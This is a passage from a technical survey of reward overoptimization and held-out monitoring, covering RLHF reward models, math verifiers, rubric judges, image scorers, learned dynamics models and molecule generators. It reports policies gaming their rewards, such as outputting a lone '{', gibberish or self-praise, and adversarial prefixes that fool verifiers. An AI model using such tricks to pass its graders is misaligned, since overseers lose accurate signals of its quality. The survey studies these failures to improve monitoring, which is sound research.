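No crowdworkers rated the chatbots in the split-data runs. Bai and colleagues considered human comparisons of successive checkpoints to be the rigorous test, but slow and expensive. They ran it on a different chatbot, their final "online" model, which they produced by retraining with fresh human data roughly every week.

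Crowdworkers talked to two checkpoints at once and chose the better reply at each turn. Bai and colleagues turned these choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, and compared them with the Elo scores that the reward model predicted. One point of reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The chatbot improved according to the crowdworkers, but by significantly less than the reward model predicted.

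There were three possible explanations. First, the reward model might have been rating the chatbot's answers too highly. Second, score differences might not add up across large gaps. If checkpoint A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, the formula gives A a 98% chance of beating C, but people may not be that consistent. Third, the prompts differed. During training, the reward model scored a single reply at the end of a conversation that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' test, the checkpoints being compared wrote every reply.

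Bai and colleagues tested these explanations by having the reward model score the crowdworkers' actual conversations. This removed a significant part of the discrepancy. Replacing the reward model's scores with only its choices of a winner made little further difference, which counts against the second explanation. The remaining discrepancy came from disagreement between the reward model and people about the same replies.

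Part of the overstatement came from the choice of prompts. A held-out proxy would have reproduced that part because it scores the same answers to the same prompts. A company that wants to know how its chatbot does in real conversations has to take its monitoring prompts from real conversations. This run had no held-out proxy, so it is unknown how much of the remaining disagreement one would have caught.

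### Llama 2 and the effect of retraining

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open models, mentions a similar check. Meta optimized its chatbot against two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. To make sure their scores did not drift away from human preferences, it also used a more general reward model trained on a variety of public comparison datasets. The researchers had not seen the scores diverge, and they suggest that regular retraining may be the reason. They report this in two sentences and show no curves.

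This is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The two reward models used in training were also trained partly on public comparison datasets, so the general model was not independent of them. Meta also collected new human comparisons every week and trained successive versions of the chatbot with updated reward models, so the chatbot was never optimized against one reward model for long. Until the fourth version, Meta trained the chatbot only to imitate its own highest-scoring answers.

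Other results in *Llama 2* do show a gap. Meta used its own reward models to compare its chatbot with ChatGPT, then had GPT-4 judge the same comparison because the reward models might be biased. GPT-4 gave the newest version a smaller advantage, though still a win rate above 60%. Human raters, who used a larger and different set of prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter version in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called 31.5% ties. Excluding ties, the Llama 2 win rate was about 53%. The different prompts make the comparison with human ratings rough, but the reward models used in training gave the highest figure, GPT-4 a lower one and people the lowest. This is the order to expect if GPT-4 shares some of the reward models' errors.

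Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the suggestion about retraining directly. They treated a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the truth. In each of four rounds, the current chatbot wrote new answers, the gold model labeled them, and they trained a new small reward model on the labels before the next optimization began.

Retraining narrowed the gap between the proxy's score and the gold score from round to round, with smaller gains after the third, but some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but it stayed positive in later rounds. The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and restarting from the original chatbot each time. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's chatbot, it did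 not recover from overoptimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores became increasingly different at high KL divergence, but plots of the average scores did not fully show this. Optimization favors the highest-scoring answers, so disagreement about those answers matters more than its effect on the average suggests.

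### A verifier that accepted a single bracket

Mathematics allows a better check, because the correct answers are known. But a simple program that compares a chatbot's answer with the reference answer may not recognize the same number in another format. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that such programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They therefore added a small language model to recheck only the answers the program had rejected.

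Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to serve as one of these verifiers. On a fixed test set, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. They then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. At each checkpoint, they drew 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers.

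The training reward and GPT-4o's reward stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward rose sharply above GPT-4o's, which fell steeply toward the end of the run. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks also dropped, and training collapsed. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{", or long, meaningless text, which the verifier marked as correct.

The best checkpoint of this run averaged 55.6% on the benchmarks. Training against the same base model without the fine-tuning reached 57.3%, and training against the program alone reached 55.0%. The fine-tuned verifier was therefore worse to train against than the base model, even though it was more accurate on the fixed test set.

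GPT-4o was a fairly independent monitor because it came from a different company and was a different kind of model from the small verifier. However, both relied on the same reference answers, so an error in those would have caused both to misgrade. Huang and colleagues also had two people grade 1,000 answers, and GPT-4o's agreement with them was almost perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). Those answers came from ordinary models, so this does not establish how well GPT-4o grades an answer that is only a bracket, but the fall in benchmark accuracy confirms that its warning was right.

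Huang and colleagues then attacked a range of verifiers by replacing the answers to 471 problems with 13 kinds of worthless text. They counted how often each verifier accepted the text. The table shows the success rates of four kinds, in percent. An "answer explanation" asserts that the answer is correct without working it out, and an "adversarial prefix" is an opening such as a claim to be an assistant that knows the answer is right.

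| Verifier | Adversarial prefix | Answer explanation | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small verifier before fine-tuning | 21.7 | 25.5 | 23.6 | 20.8 |
| Small verifier after fine-tuning | 35.0 | 27.6 | 29.5 | 10.6 |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 22.1 | 28.5 | 5.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 4.5 | 37.8 | 18.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

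The two 72-billion-parameter models show that size alone does not protect a verifier. Several verifiers in the table wrongly give high scores to the same text, so one used as a monitor could keep giving high scores while a policy exploited another.

Before fine-tuning, the small verifier accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, but the policy trained against it never exploited this. The verifier's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was not strong enough to find the weakness. If so, the lack of a gap between the two rewards showed only that this policy had not exploited the verifier, and a stronger policy might have.

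*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict such discoveries before training begins, using the same 13 kinds of text and some others. Discovery depends on both how often the policy already writes a given kind of text and how often the verifier accepts it. In one setup, a policy writes a worthless string about 4% of the time and the verifier accepts it about 10% of the time. This produces roughly one false reward per training step, or about 300 over a 300-step run. In an earlier experiment with a deliberately flawed verifier, about that many false rewards led to exploitation.

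xVerify-3B, the verifier that best resisted attack, gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning makes a verifier easier to attack, because misleading text can steer that reasoning. When they trained a policy against xVerify-3B, the verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run.

Results from open-ended tasks suggest the opposite. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against judges with 1.7 billion parameters, only some of which reasoned before scoring. Every policy eventually earned very high scores from its own judge. When scored by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model used as the gold standard, the policies trained against non-reasoning judges ended up very bad. Those trained against reasoning judges peaked higher and declined less, but still declined.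 Reasoning may help more when a judge has to weigh the quality of an answer than when it only has to match the answer to a reference. The disagreement could also come from differences in the two studies' models or training.

### Planting a known error

In ordinary training runs nobody knows in advance which error a policy will exploit, or exactly when it starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the error there themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, a language model grades each answer against a list of criteria. A second judge, built on the same model, checks the answer for one planted feature and adds a bonus if it finds it:

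$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained the policy on the biased score and tracked the clean score separately.

The average difference between the two scores is half the share of answers that have the feature. If 40% of answers praise themselves, the difference is 0.2. CHERRL is an unusually easy case for monitoring because the clean score is certain not to contain the planted error. Strictly speaking, the clean score isn't a held-out proxy, since it is part of the reward. The clean judge's own mistakes go into both scores, so the difference cannot reveal them.

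Wang and colleagues tested all four features on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. In those runs the biased score kept climbing while the clean score leveled off or fell. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the format in the medical task. Wang and colleagues think the policy rarely produced these by chance.

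They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which both the gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
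| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each task, the policy began exploiting features with higher odds ratios earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to accompany good answers, training reinforces both together, so the policy soon produces the feature often enough to discover the bonus. There were only six runs, but the pattern also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

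Exploitation usually spread fast once it had begun. The exception was the format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. The policy was also less reliable at producing the format on request, succeeding in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Wang and colleagues also ran the finished policies on benchmarks to get evidence beyond the judges. On a test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7, and training without a planted bias raised this to 33.3. The three exploited runs ended between 23.7 and 27.3. On the medical benchmark, the original model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Two of the exploited runs finished slightly above the original, at 43.2 and 44.4, while the self-praising policy dropped to 36.1. Exploitation can therefore remove most of the gain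 from training without making the policy worse than the original model.

On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares pairs of answers, the policy that had learned to praise itself in the instruction task scored higher (10.5) than the policy trained without the bias (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge has preferences that match some of the exploits. A company using that judge as its held-out proxy would have seen the exploited policy score higher.

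Wang and colleagues also used CHERRL to test detectors that never see the clean score. They built an agent that reads the training logs, compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the policy is exploiting, and searches for the step where the exploitation began. The better of its two versions found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately found nothing in three of the six runs, and showing them the biased score did not help. A developer could run such an agent alongside a held-out proxy, since it looks for changes in the text and doesn't depend on a second set of scores.

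### Runs that people rated along the way

Few studies collect human ratings during training. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, collected them at ten checkpoints, on tasks that included summarizing, following instructions and answering long questions. When policies were trained on summaries with GPT-4 as a fixed judge, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the last. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, it fell from 0.79 to 0.58.

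Akter and colleagues also measured how well different warning signs identified the answers that human raters had marked as exploitation. They used F1, which combines the share of real cases a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Disagreement among an ensemble of reward models scored 0.687, answer length alone scored 0.534, and tracking the correlation between the judge and people scored 0.694. Their own method, which rewrites an answer's formatting and content separately and raises an alarm if the score depends mostly on the formatting, scored 0.734. Disagreement among reward models was therefore a useful sign, nearly as good as tracking the correlation with people, which requires human ratings. But it still missed cases or raised false alarms fairly often.

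### Image generators

People can often see exploitation in pictures at a glance. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), an image generator was trained against HPSv2, a model of human preferences. Its pictures had become badly over-saturated by around step 160, but its scores kept rising.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1-billion-parameter image generator and tracked its scores from eight models. Training against HPS, a human-preference model, raised the HPS score and an aesthetics score, while scores for matching the prompt fell. Training against an object detector, which rewards pictures for containing the requested objects, raised the detector's score, while scores for preference and aesthetics fell. Most of these models measure different things, so a gap between their scores could be a trade-off between beauty and accuracy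 rather than exploitation.

A fairer comparison is between HPS and PickScore. Both were fine-tuned from CLIP, a model that relates images to text, on human preferences about pictures, but they used different preference data, much like the two halves of Anthropic's split. PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards, including HPS. So a held-out proxy can give a warning even when it shares a pretrained model with the reward.

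The scorers also often failed to penalize visual defects. Under every reward that Hong and colleagues tried, the pictures contained duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and objects that merged into one another. To test whether scorers penalize such defects, they assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one that people had marked as free of them and one that had them. They tested eight existing scorers, six of which they had also tracked during training. Random guessing would get 50% on this test. HPS got 53%, and the best of the eight got 68%. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the pairs, and the aesthetic scorer scored the defective picture higher in 118.

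## How do several learned dynamics models check a policy trained inside them?

A reward model scores an answer after the chatbot has written it, whereas a dynamics model also produces the situations in which the policy acts. One wrong prediction can therefore put the policy in a state that could never occur, and every later prediction starts from there.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent in 2018 to play Doom, a shooting game, entirely inside a learned model of the game. The agent scored well there partly because it had learned to extinguish the fireballs coming toward it, which is impossible in the real game. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot trained to grab a box inside a learned simulator. In one simulated run, the robot's hand stayed well away from the box and pulled it closer with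 what the paper calls an "invisible force".

### Why the policy ends up where the model is wrong

Where data are scarce, a dynamics model's predictions are unreliable, and some are too favorable to the policy while others are too unfavorable. Optimization steers the policy toward states where the predictions are too favorable, so even errors that average zero over all states won't average zero over the states the policy visits.

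Kurutach and colleagues saw the result when they trained a policy for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, inside a single learned model. By the end of each round of optimization, the predicted return was rising while the real return was falling. ("Real" here means the physics simulator that stood in for an actual robot.)

Testing the agent from new starting states doesn't reveal this exploit, because an agent that can extinguish fireballs in the learned Doom model can do so from those states too. To detect it, the developer needs to test the agent in a different model or in the real game.

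### ME-TRPO, step by step

Kurutach and colleagues used several models in an algorithm called ME-TRPO, short for model-ensemble trust-region policy optimization. It repeats the following steps.

1. Run the current policy in the real environment for 3,000 time steps (6,000 for a humanoid) and add the results to the data.
2. Fit $K$ neural networks to the data. All of them see the same data and differ only in their initial weights and the order of the training batches.
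3. Train the policy on imagined runs. At every imagined step, pick one of the $K$ networks at random to predict the next state.
4. After every 5 policy updates, estimate the policy's return in each network separately, and compute the share of networks in which it has improved.
5. Continue as long as that share is above 70%. If it falls below, allow up to 25 more updates in case the policy recovers, then stop and go back to step 1.

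The random choice in step 3 makes an error specific to one model hard to exploit. Suppose one network out of five wrongly predicts that a robot can push off from empty air, and the trick earns reward only if it works ten times in a row. The chance of drawing the faulty network all ten times is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. Averaging the five predictions, or taking their median, did not prevent overfitting, and performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, dropped in later rounds.

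The share in step 4 is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat\eta_k(\text{new policy}) > \hat\eta_k(\text{old policy})\big]$$

where $\hat\eta_k$ is the return estimated in network $k$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the new policy does better and 0 otherwise. With $K = 5$, the share can only be a multiple of 20%, so at least four networks have to show an improvement. The table gives made-up returns at three successive checks, comparing each policy with the one at the check before.

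| Network | Update 20 | Update 25 | Update 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 112 | 125 |
| 2 | 96 | 105 | 113 |
| 3 | 103 | 110 | 106 |
| 4 | 98 | 101 | 97 |
| 5 | 101 | 99 | 95 |
| Average | 99.6 | 105.4 | 107.2 |
| Share improved | – | 80% | 40% |

At update 25, four of the five networks show an improvement and training continues. At update 30 only two do, so the check fails. The average return is still rising because networks 1 and 2 predict large gains, which may well be errors that the policy exploits. Counting networks instead of averaging their returns keeps one or two badly exploited networks from determining the result. It doesn't help if all five make the same error, because then they all show an improvement.

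### When the real return was not the best stopping signal

Kurutach and colleagues compared six ways to decide when to stop, each with five networks. The six were the vote described above, a single network's estimate, the average return in the imagined training runs, a limit of 5 updates, a limit of 50 updates, and an oracle that measured the policy's real return.

The vote worked well across the environments. A fixed limit also worked well when set to the right number, but that number has to be found by trial. Surprisingly, the oracle was not the best method. Kurutach and colleagues explain that it was too cautious. In ME-TRPO the policy also collects the data for the next round, and if training stops whenever the policy's real return falls, the policy has little chance to explore. The networks then get too little data from the states where their predictions are wrong, so they stay inaccurate.

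Letting a policy exploit a learned model for a while is useful if the policy will then act in the real environment and produce data that correct the model. The humanoid's developers deliberately ran the exploiting policy on the real robot and retrained the simulator on the recordings, and the invisible force disappeared. A company about to deploy its policy won't have another chance to correct the model, so the right thing for it to watch is the real return rather than the learned models' estimates.

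### What a held-out version would look like

ME-TRPO trains the policy on all the networks it uses to check the policy, so none of them is held out. A strict held-out check with five networks would generate the imagined steps with four and use the fifth only to evaluate the policy. It would also fit the fifth to separate data, because changing only the random seed makes a network only slightly independent of the others.

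Both changes have drawbacks. Real data are hard to collect, and a network fitted to a smaller portion is less accurate. The policy would also have fewer networks to train on, and Kurutach and colleagues found that performance kept improving as they increased the number of networks from one to 5, 10 and 20. Holding out one network of 20 would presumably hurt less than holding out one of five.

A developer can use a held-out dynamics model in two ways. The first is to run the policy in it from the start and measure the score gap, which is the difference between the total return there and the return in the training model. The second is to take the states and actions from an imagined run in the training model and use the held-out model to predict the next state at each step. The *disagreement* between the two models shows where in the run their predictions differ, but some differences in predicted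 states have no effect on the return.

### How small errors grow over a long run

In an imagined run, each prediction becomes the input to the next one. Suppose every prediction adds an error of 0.01 and the environment multiplies any existing error by $L$ at each step:

$$e_{t+1} = L\,e_t + 0.01$$

With $L = 1$, the error after 50 steps is 0.5. With $L = 1.1$, as for a robot losing its balance, it is 11.6. With $L = 0.9$, as for a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, it never exceeds 0.1. A one-step error that is harmless in one task can therefore make a model useless in another.

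Training robots in video generated by a model can make a failure look like a success, because the model's errors accumulate. *WoVR* (2026) shows long imagined runs that end with the task completed, although the same actions failed in reality. To reduce this problem, it starts many of the runs close to decisive moments, such as contact with an object, so that errors have fewer steps to accumulate.

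A developer uses a monitor to compare a new checkpoint with an old one, so a model's errors matter most when they change which policy ranks higher. If the model overestimates both returns by 10 points, the ranking is still correct. But the new policy has usually moved further from the data, so the model's estimate of its return is likely to contain more error.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows mathematically that if policies can vary continuously, any two dynamics models will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This holds whether the comparison is between a learned model and reality or between two learned models. Apart from those exceptions, a held-out model and the training model will therefore always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so the size of the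 disagreement is what matters.

The paper derives a limit on the size of the reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ as much as one now, so that the policy effectively looks $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to any outcome of the next step. Then the models cannot both prefer opposite policies by more than $\varepsilon$ as long as

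$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the right-hand side is 11 steps. To reach 101 steps with the same $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ has to shrink to 0.0001, so looking about ten times further ahead requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

The limit is tight, but it describes the worst case, and many pairs of models will do much better. It is also hard to apply, because $\delta$ covers every state and action, including those without data. A developer could estimate $\delta$ between two learned models, but models that share an error can be close to each other and far from reality.

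### Disagreement as a stop sign or a penalty

ME-TRPO can correct its models with new data. *Offline* reinforcement learning has only a fixed set of recordings, so an error that the policy exploits stays in the model. Two methods from 2020 therefore try to keep the policy away from states where the model is unreliable.

*MOReL* (2020) trains an ensemble and computes the largest distance between any two members' predictions for the next state:

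$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

If the models' predictions for a state and action differ by more than a threshold, the method treats that pair as unknown. The imagined run then moves to a halt state with a large negative reward and stays there.

*MOPO* (2020) lets the run continue but subtracts a penalty $\lambda\,u(s,a)$ from the reward, where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. If $u$ reflects the model's error, the learned policy is guaranteed to do about as well as any policy that stays where $u$ is small. In practice, each ensemble member predicts a single best guess and a range for the next state, and MOPO uses the widest range any member gives as $u$, rather than the disagreement between members.

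Neither method keeps a held-out model for monitoring, but both are informative about monitoring because they rely on the same assumption, that a model's error is large where an ensemble is uncertain.

### Does disagreement track the real error?

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this assumption under exploitation. They trained policies inside learned models without any penalty and picked the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They loaded each state and action from these policies' imagined runs into the physics simulator to see what would really have happened. For comparison, they measured the models' errors on recordings of other policies that the models had not trained on.

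The table shows the rank correlation between several uncertainty measures and the true error of the predicted next state. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the predictions in exactly the same order as their true errors. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
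| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Widest predicted range (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| One member against the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first three measures work fairly well, but on HalfCheetah they are clearly worse for policies that exploit the learned models, which are the ones a monitor has to catch. On Hopper they are barely worse, and two tasks are too few to say which result is typical.

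The measure in the last row compares one member with the rest, which is close to what a held-out model does. Its result may be less alarming for held-out models than it looks, because the measure compares the members' whole predicted distributions, including their uncertainty estimates, and Lu and colleagues think it is too sensitive to the quality of those estimates. A developer who holds out a dynamics model would do better to compare only the predicted states.

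Lu and colleagues also found that errors came in spikes, from which the run could recover, rather than building up steadily as they do in the simple recurrence above. The ensemble's standard deviation detected the largest tenth of errors well, with an AUC of 0.90. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen large error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen smaller one.) It was less good at detecting states far from the training data, with an AUC of 0.79, partly because the models were sometimes accurate there.

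#### Models that predict in a learned space

In those experiments, a robot's state was a short list of joint positions and speeds. Newer *world models*, which are learned simulators of video or robot environments, often compress camera images into a *latent state*, a learned list of numbers, and predict the next latent state. Disagreement among these models can fail as a check and make the policy look safe when it isn't.

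In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of model used in Dreamer, a widely used method for training policies on imagined runs. They trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state. These networks did not generate the imagined runs or supply any reward, so they were closer to held-out models than ME-TRPO's networks were, although they shared the main model's latent states.

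The real error in the robot's body position kept growing over imagined runs of 50 steps. Disagreement among the models stayed low throughout runs that began in a familiar state. In runs that began in an unfamiliar state, it started high but soon fell to the same low level. The main model also systematically overestimated the rewards.

Berger and colleagues explain this by an attraction toward familiar states. When the model can't predict the next state well, its predictions drift toward something common in its training data, such as a robot running well, while the real robot would be doing something else. All five networks have learned the familiar state, so their predictions agree. The evidence for this attraction is a set of plots, which they treat as observations, not proof. However, they measured the mismatch between disagreement and error directly on four tasks.

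Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, used three networks to predict how a T-shaped block moves when a robot pushes it. All three worked on the output of the same pretrained image network, whose weights stayed fixed. The rank correlation between disagreement among them and the error in the block's position was 0.56 one step ahead, but fell to 0.22 after 15 imagined steps. Unlike in Dreamer, disagreement kept growing over the run, but so did the error, and counting the steps ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

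They then changed the environment without retraining the networks. On a slippery floor, the position error rose to 2.8 times its normal level while disagreement *fell* by 23%. A change of lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%. The networks largely ignored how the block had been moving in the previous frames, which was the only sign that the floor had become slippery. A slippery floor is not exploitation, but for a monitor the result is the same as with any shared error. All three networks were wrong together, so they had nothing to disagree about. (The networks had only about 5% of the original model's training steps, though the original also ignored the block's motion.)

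#### Right order, wrong size

Disagreement between models can rank errors well yet greatly understate their size. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) trains policies for real robots with a MOPO-style penalty based on five predictors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tests the model released with that paper on recordings of a four-legged robot. Over 100 imagined steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error, higher than the step count had.

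After 100 steps, the disagreement among the five predictors was usually smaller than their error. Only 4.6% of errors were smaller than one standard deviation of the predictions, compared with the roughly 68% expected if disagreement measured the error correctly. One reason is that the predictors share 89% of their parameters. Another is that the released code averages the five predictions at every step and feeds the average back to all of them, so no predictor continues from its own predictions. When Singh let each predictor do so, the share of errors smaller than one standard deviation rose to 33%.

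A developer who compares returns between models should therefore run the policy separately in each, as ME-TRPO does for its vote. Singh's results also show why one fixed penalty strength can't correct the problem: to cover 68% of the errors, disagreement would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step and 31 times larger at 100 steps. Singh didn't train a policy, so it is unknown how well the ranking holds up under exploitation.

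#### Uncertain is not the same as dangerous

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, had a simulated robot find its way among moving obstacles. The robot's planner predicted the outcomes of 50 possible action sequences and picked the best. Without any penalty, 26% of runs ended in a collision. Penalizing disagreement among three dynamics models raised this to 34%.

The correlation between the models' disagreement and closeness to a collision was only about 0.1. The models disagreed where the next state was hard to predict, and Wang thinks avoiding those places pushed the robot into narrow corridors, where the next state was predictable but obstacles were near. A small network trained on records of past collisions reduced the collision rate to 14%. Wang limits the finding to settings like this one, where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and a small change in position can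 cause a crash. In such settings, a monitor that compares predicted returns or predicted collisions is more relevant than one that compares predicted states.

### Second models trained on real outcomes

The collision network differs from another ensemble member because it learned from real outcomes. Several recent projects use a second model of this kind to check imagined videos.

*HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to estimate how unreliable each eight-frame piece of imagined video is. The training examples come from feeding recorded actions into the world model and comparing the imagined frames with the real ones. The network's score changes the reward, so the policy can learn to exploit that network as well.

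Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, train a second model, an "auditor", to recognize exploitation. They start with 32,000 pairs, each consisting of an imagined video and a run of the same actions in a standard robot simulator, which stands in for reality. A reward model scores the imagined video on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor is trained to detect cases where that score was at least 0.58, the quality of the simulator run was at most 0.42, and the two differed by at least 0.20. Its only inputs are the reward model's outputs and simple statistics of the video, so it can flag exploitation before anyone executes the actions.

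Kong and colleagues use the auditor to choose training examples for a robot policy. A new example replaces the existing one only if the reward model scores it clearly higher and the auditor rates that score as trustworthy. Policies trained on the resulting examples succeeded in 76.25% of trials, compared with 73.25% for those trained on the original examples. The auditor accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of the improvement, a small gain for the effort of collecting real outcomes.

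In the same experiments, a reward model given imagined videos picked the best of five action sequences 33% of the time, while one given recordings of the actual runs did so 51% of the time. This gap came from errors in the imagined videos, so a second reward model given the same videos could not have closed it.

A close match between imagined and real results before training may not last once a policy is optimized in the world model. *WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between success rates in a world model and on a real robot, over six combinations of task and policy with 120 runs of each in both settings. That comparison came before any reinforcement learning in the world model, so none of the policies had yet been rewarded for finding its errors. Repeating the comparison after training would show whether the match still held.

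## Does a growing gap always mean exploitation?

Two proxies can disagree about high-scoring outputs before any optimization begins. Optimization then produces more of these outputs, so the gap between the proxies' scores grows even if the optimizer exploits nothing beyond what ordinary selection would. In drug design, this possibility led two groups of researchers to draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

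### A molecule generator with two controls

In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) optimized molecules against a classifier that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) described that experiment in detail and reran it in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*.

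The data came from ChEMBL, a public database of measured activities. There were three datasets, one for each protein, and all were small.

| Protein | Molecules | Active | Active molecules in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR | 842 | 40 | 20 |
| JAK2 | 667 | 140 | 70 |
| DRD2 | 842 | 59 | about 30 |

Renz and colleagues split each dataset into random halves with the same share of active molecules, then trained three random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active. The training proxy and the *model control* were trained on the same half with different random seeds, and the *data control* was trained on the other half. Both controls were held-out proxies.

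Three kinds of generator then searched for molecules with high training scores. One was a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines molecules. Another was a neural network that writes molecules as text and learns from its highest-scoring outputs. The third used particle swarm optimization to search a compressed representation of molecules.

The training score rose throughout, while both control scores lagged behind it and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting errors of the training proxy. A low model control score suggested that they were exploiting quirks of one trained forest, and a low data control score suggested quirks of one half of the data. The generated molecules also resembled the first half of the data more than the second, which seemed to support their conclusion. They advised stopping the optimization when the control scores stop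 rising.

That advice has a serious drawback when there is so little data. Langevin and colleagues point out that the data control takes up a large part of the dataset, which makes the training proxy less accurate. For EGFR, it leaves the training proxy with 20 active molecules.

### The disagreement that was already there

Langevin and colleagues objected mainly to Renz and colleagues' untested assumption that an ordinary molecule with a high training score would also get high control scores. Renz and colleagues expected this because all three forests had the same design and predicted the same property. Chemists often treat such models as interchangeable.

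The forests had similar AUCs, so they were about equally good at ranking active molecules above inactive ones. But the AUC depends on the whole ranking, and two forests can rank most molecules alike while disagreeing about the few at the top, which are the ones an optimizer looks for. This kind of reasoning is common in another field too. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveys studies that used a fitted model to evaluate decisions, and 47% of them defended the evaluation by citing the model's predictive accuracy.

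To test the assumption, Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset before splitting the rest in half. For EGFR, this tenth had about 84 molecules, and only about four would be active. They enlarged it tenfold by swapping chemical groups on the molecules' phenyl rings, a standard way for chemists to explore variants. Nobody had measured the variants' activity, but the test needed only the forests' scores.

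The training and data control scores disagreed more as the training score rose. Among the highest-scoring molecules that no generator had produced, the average difference was about 0.3 in all three datasets. For EGFR, the top molecules in this group had training scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2.

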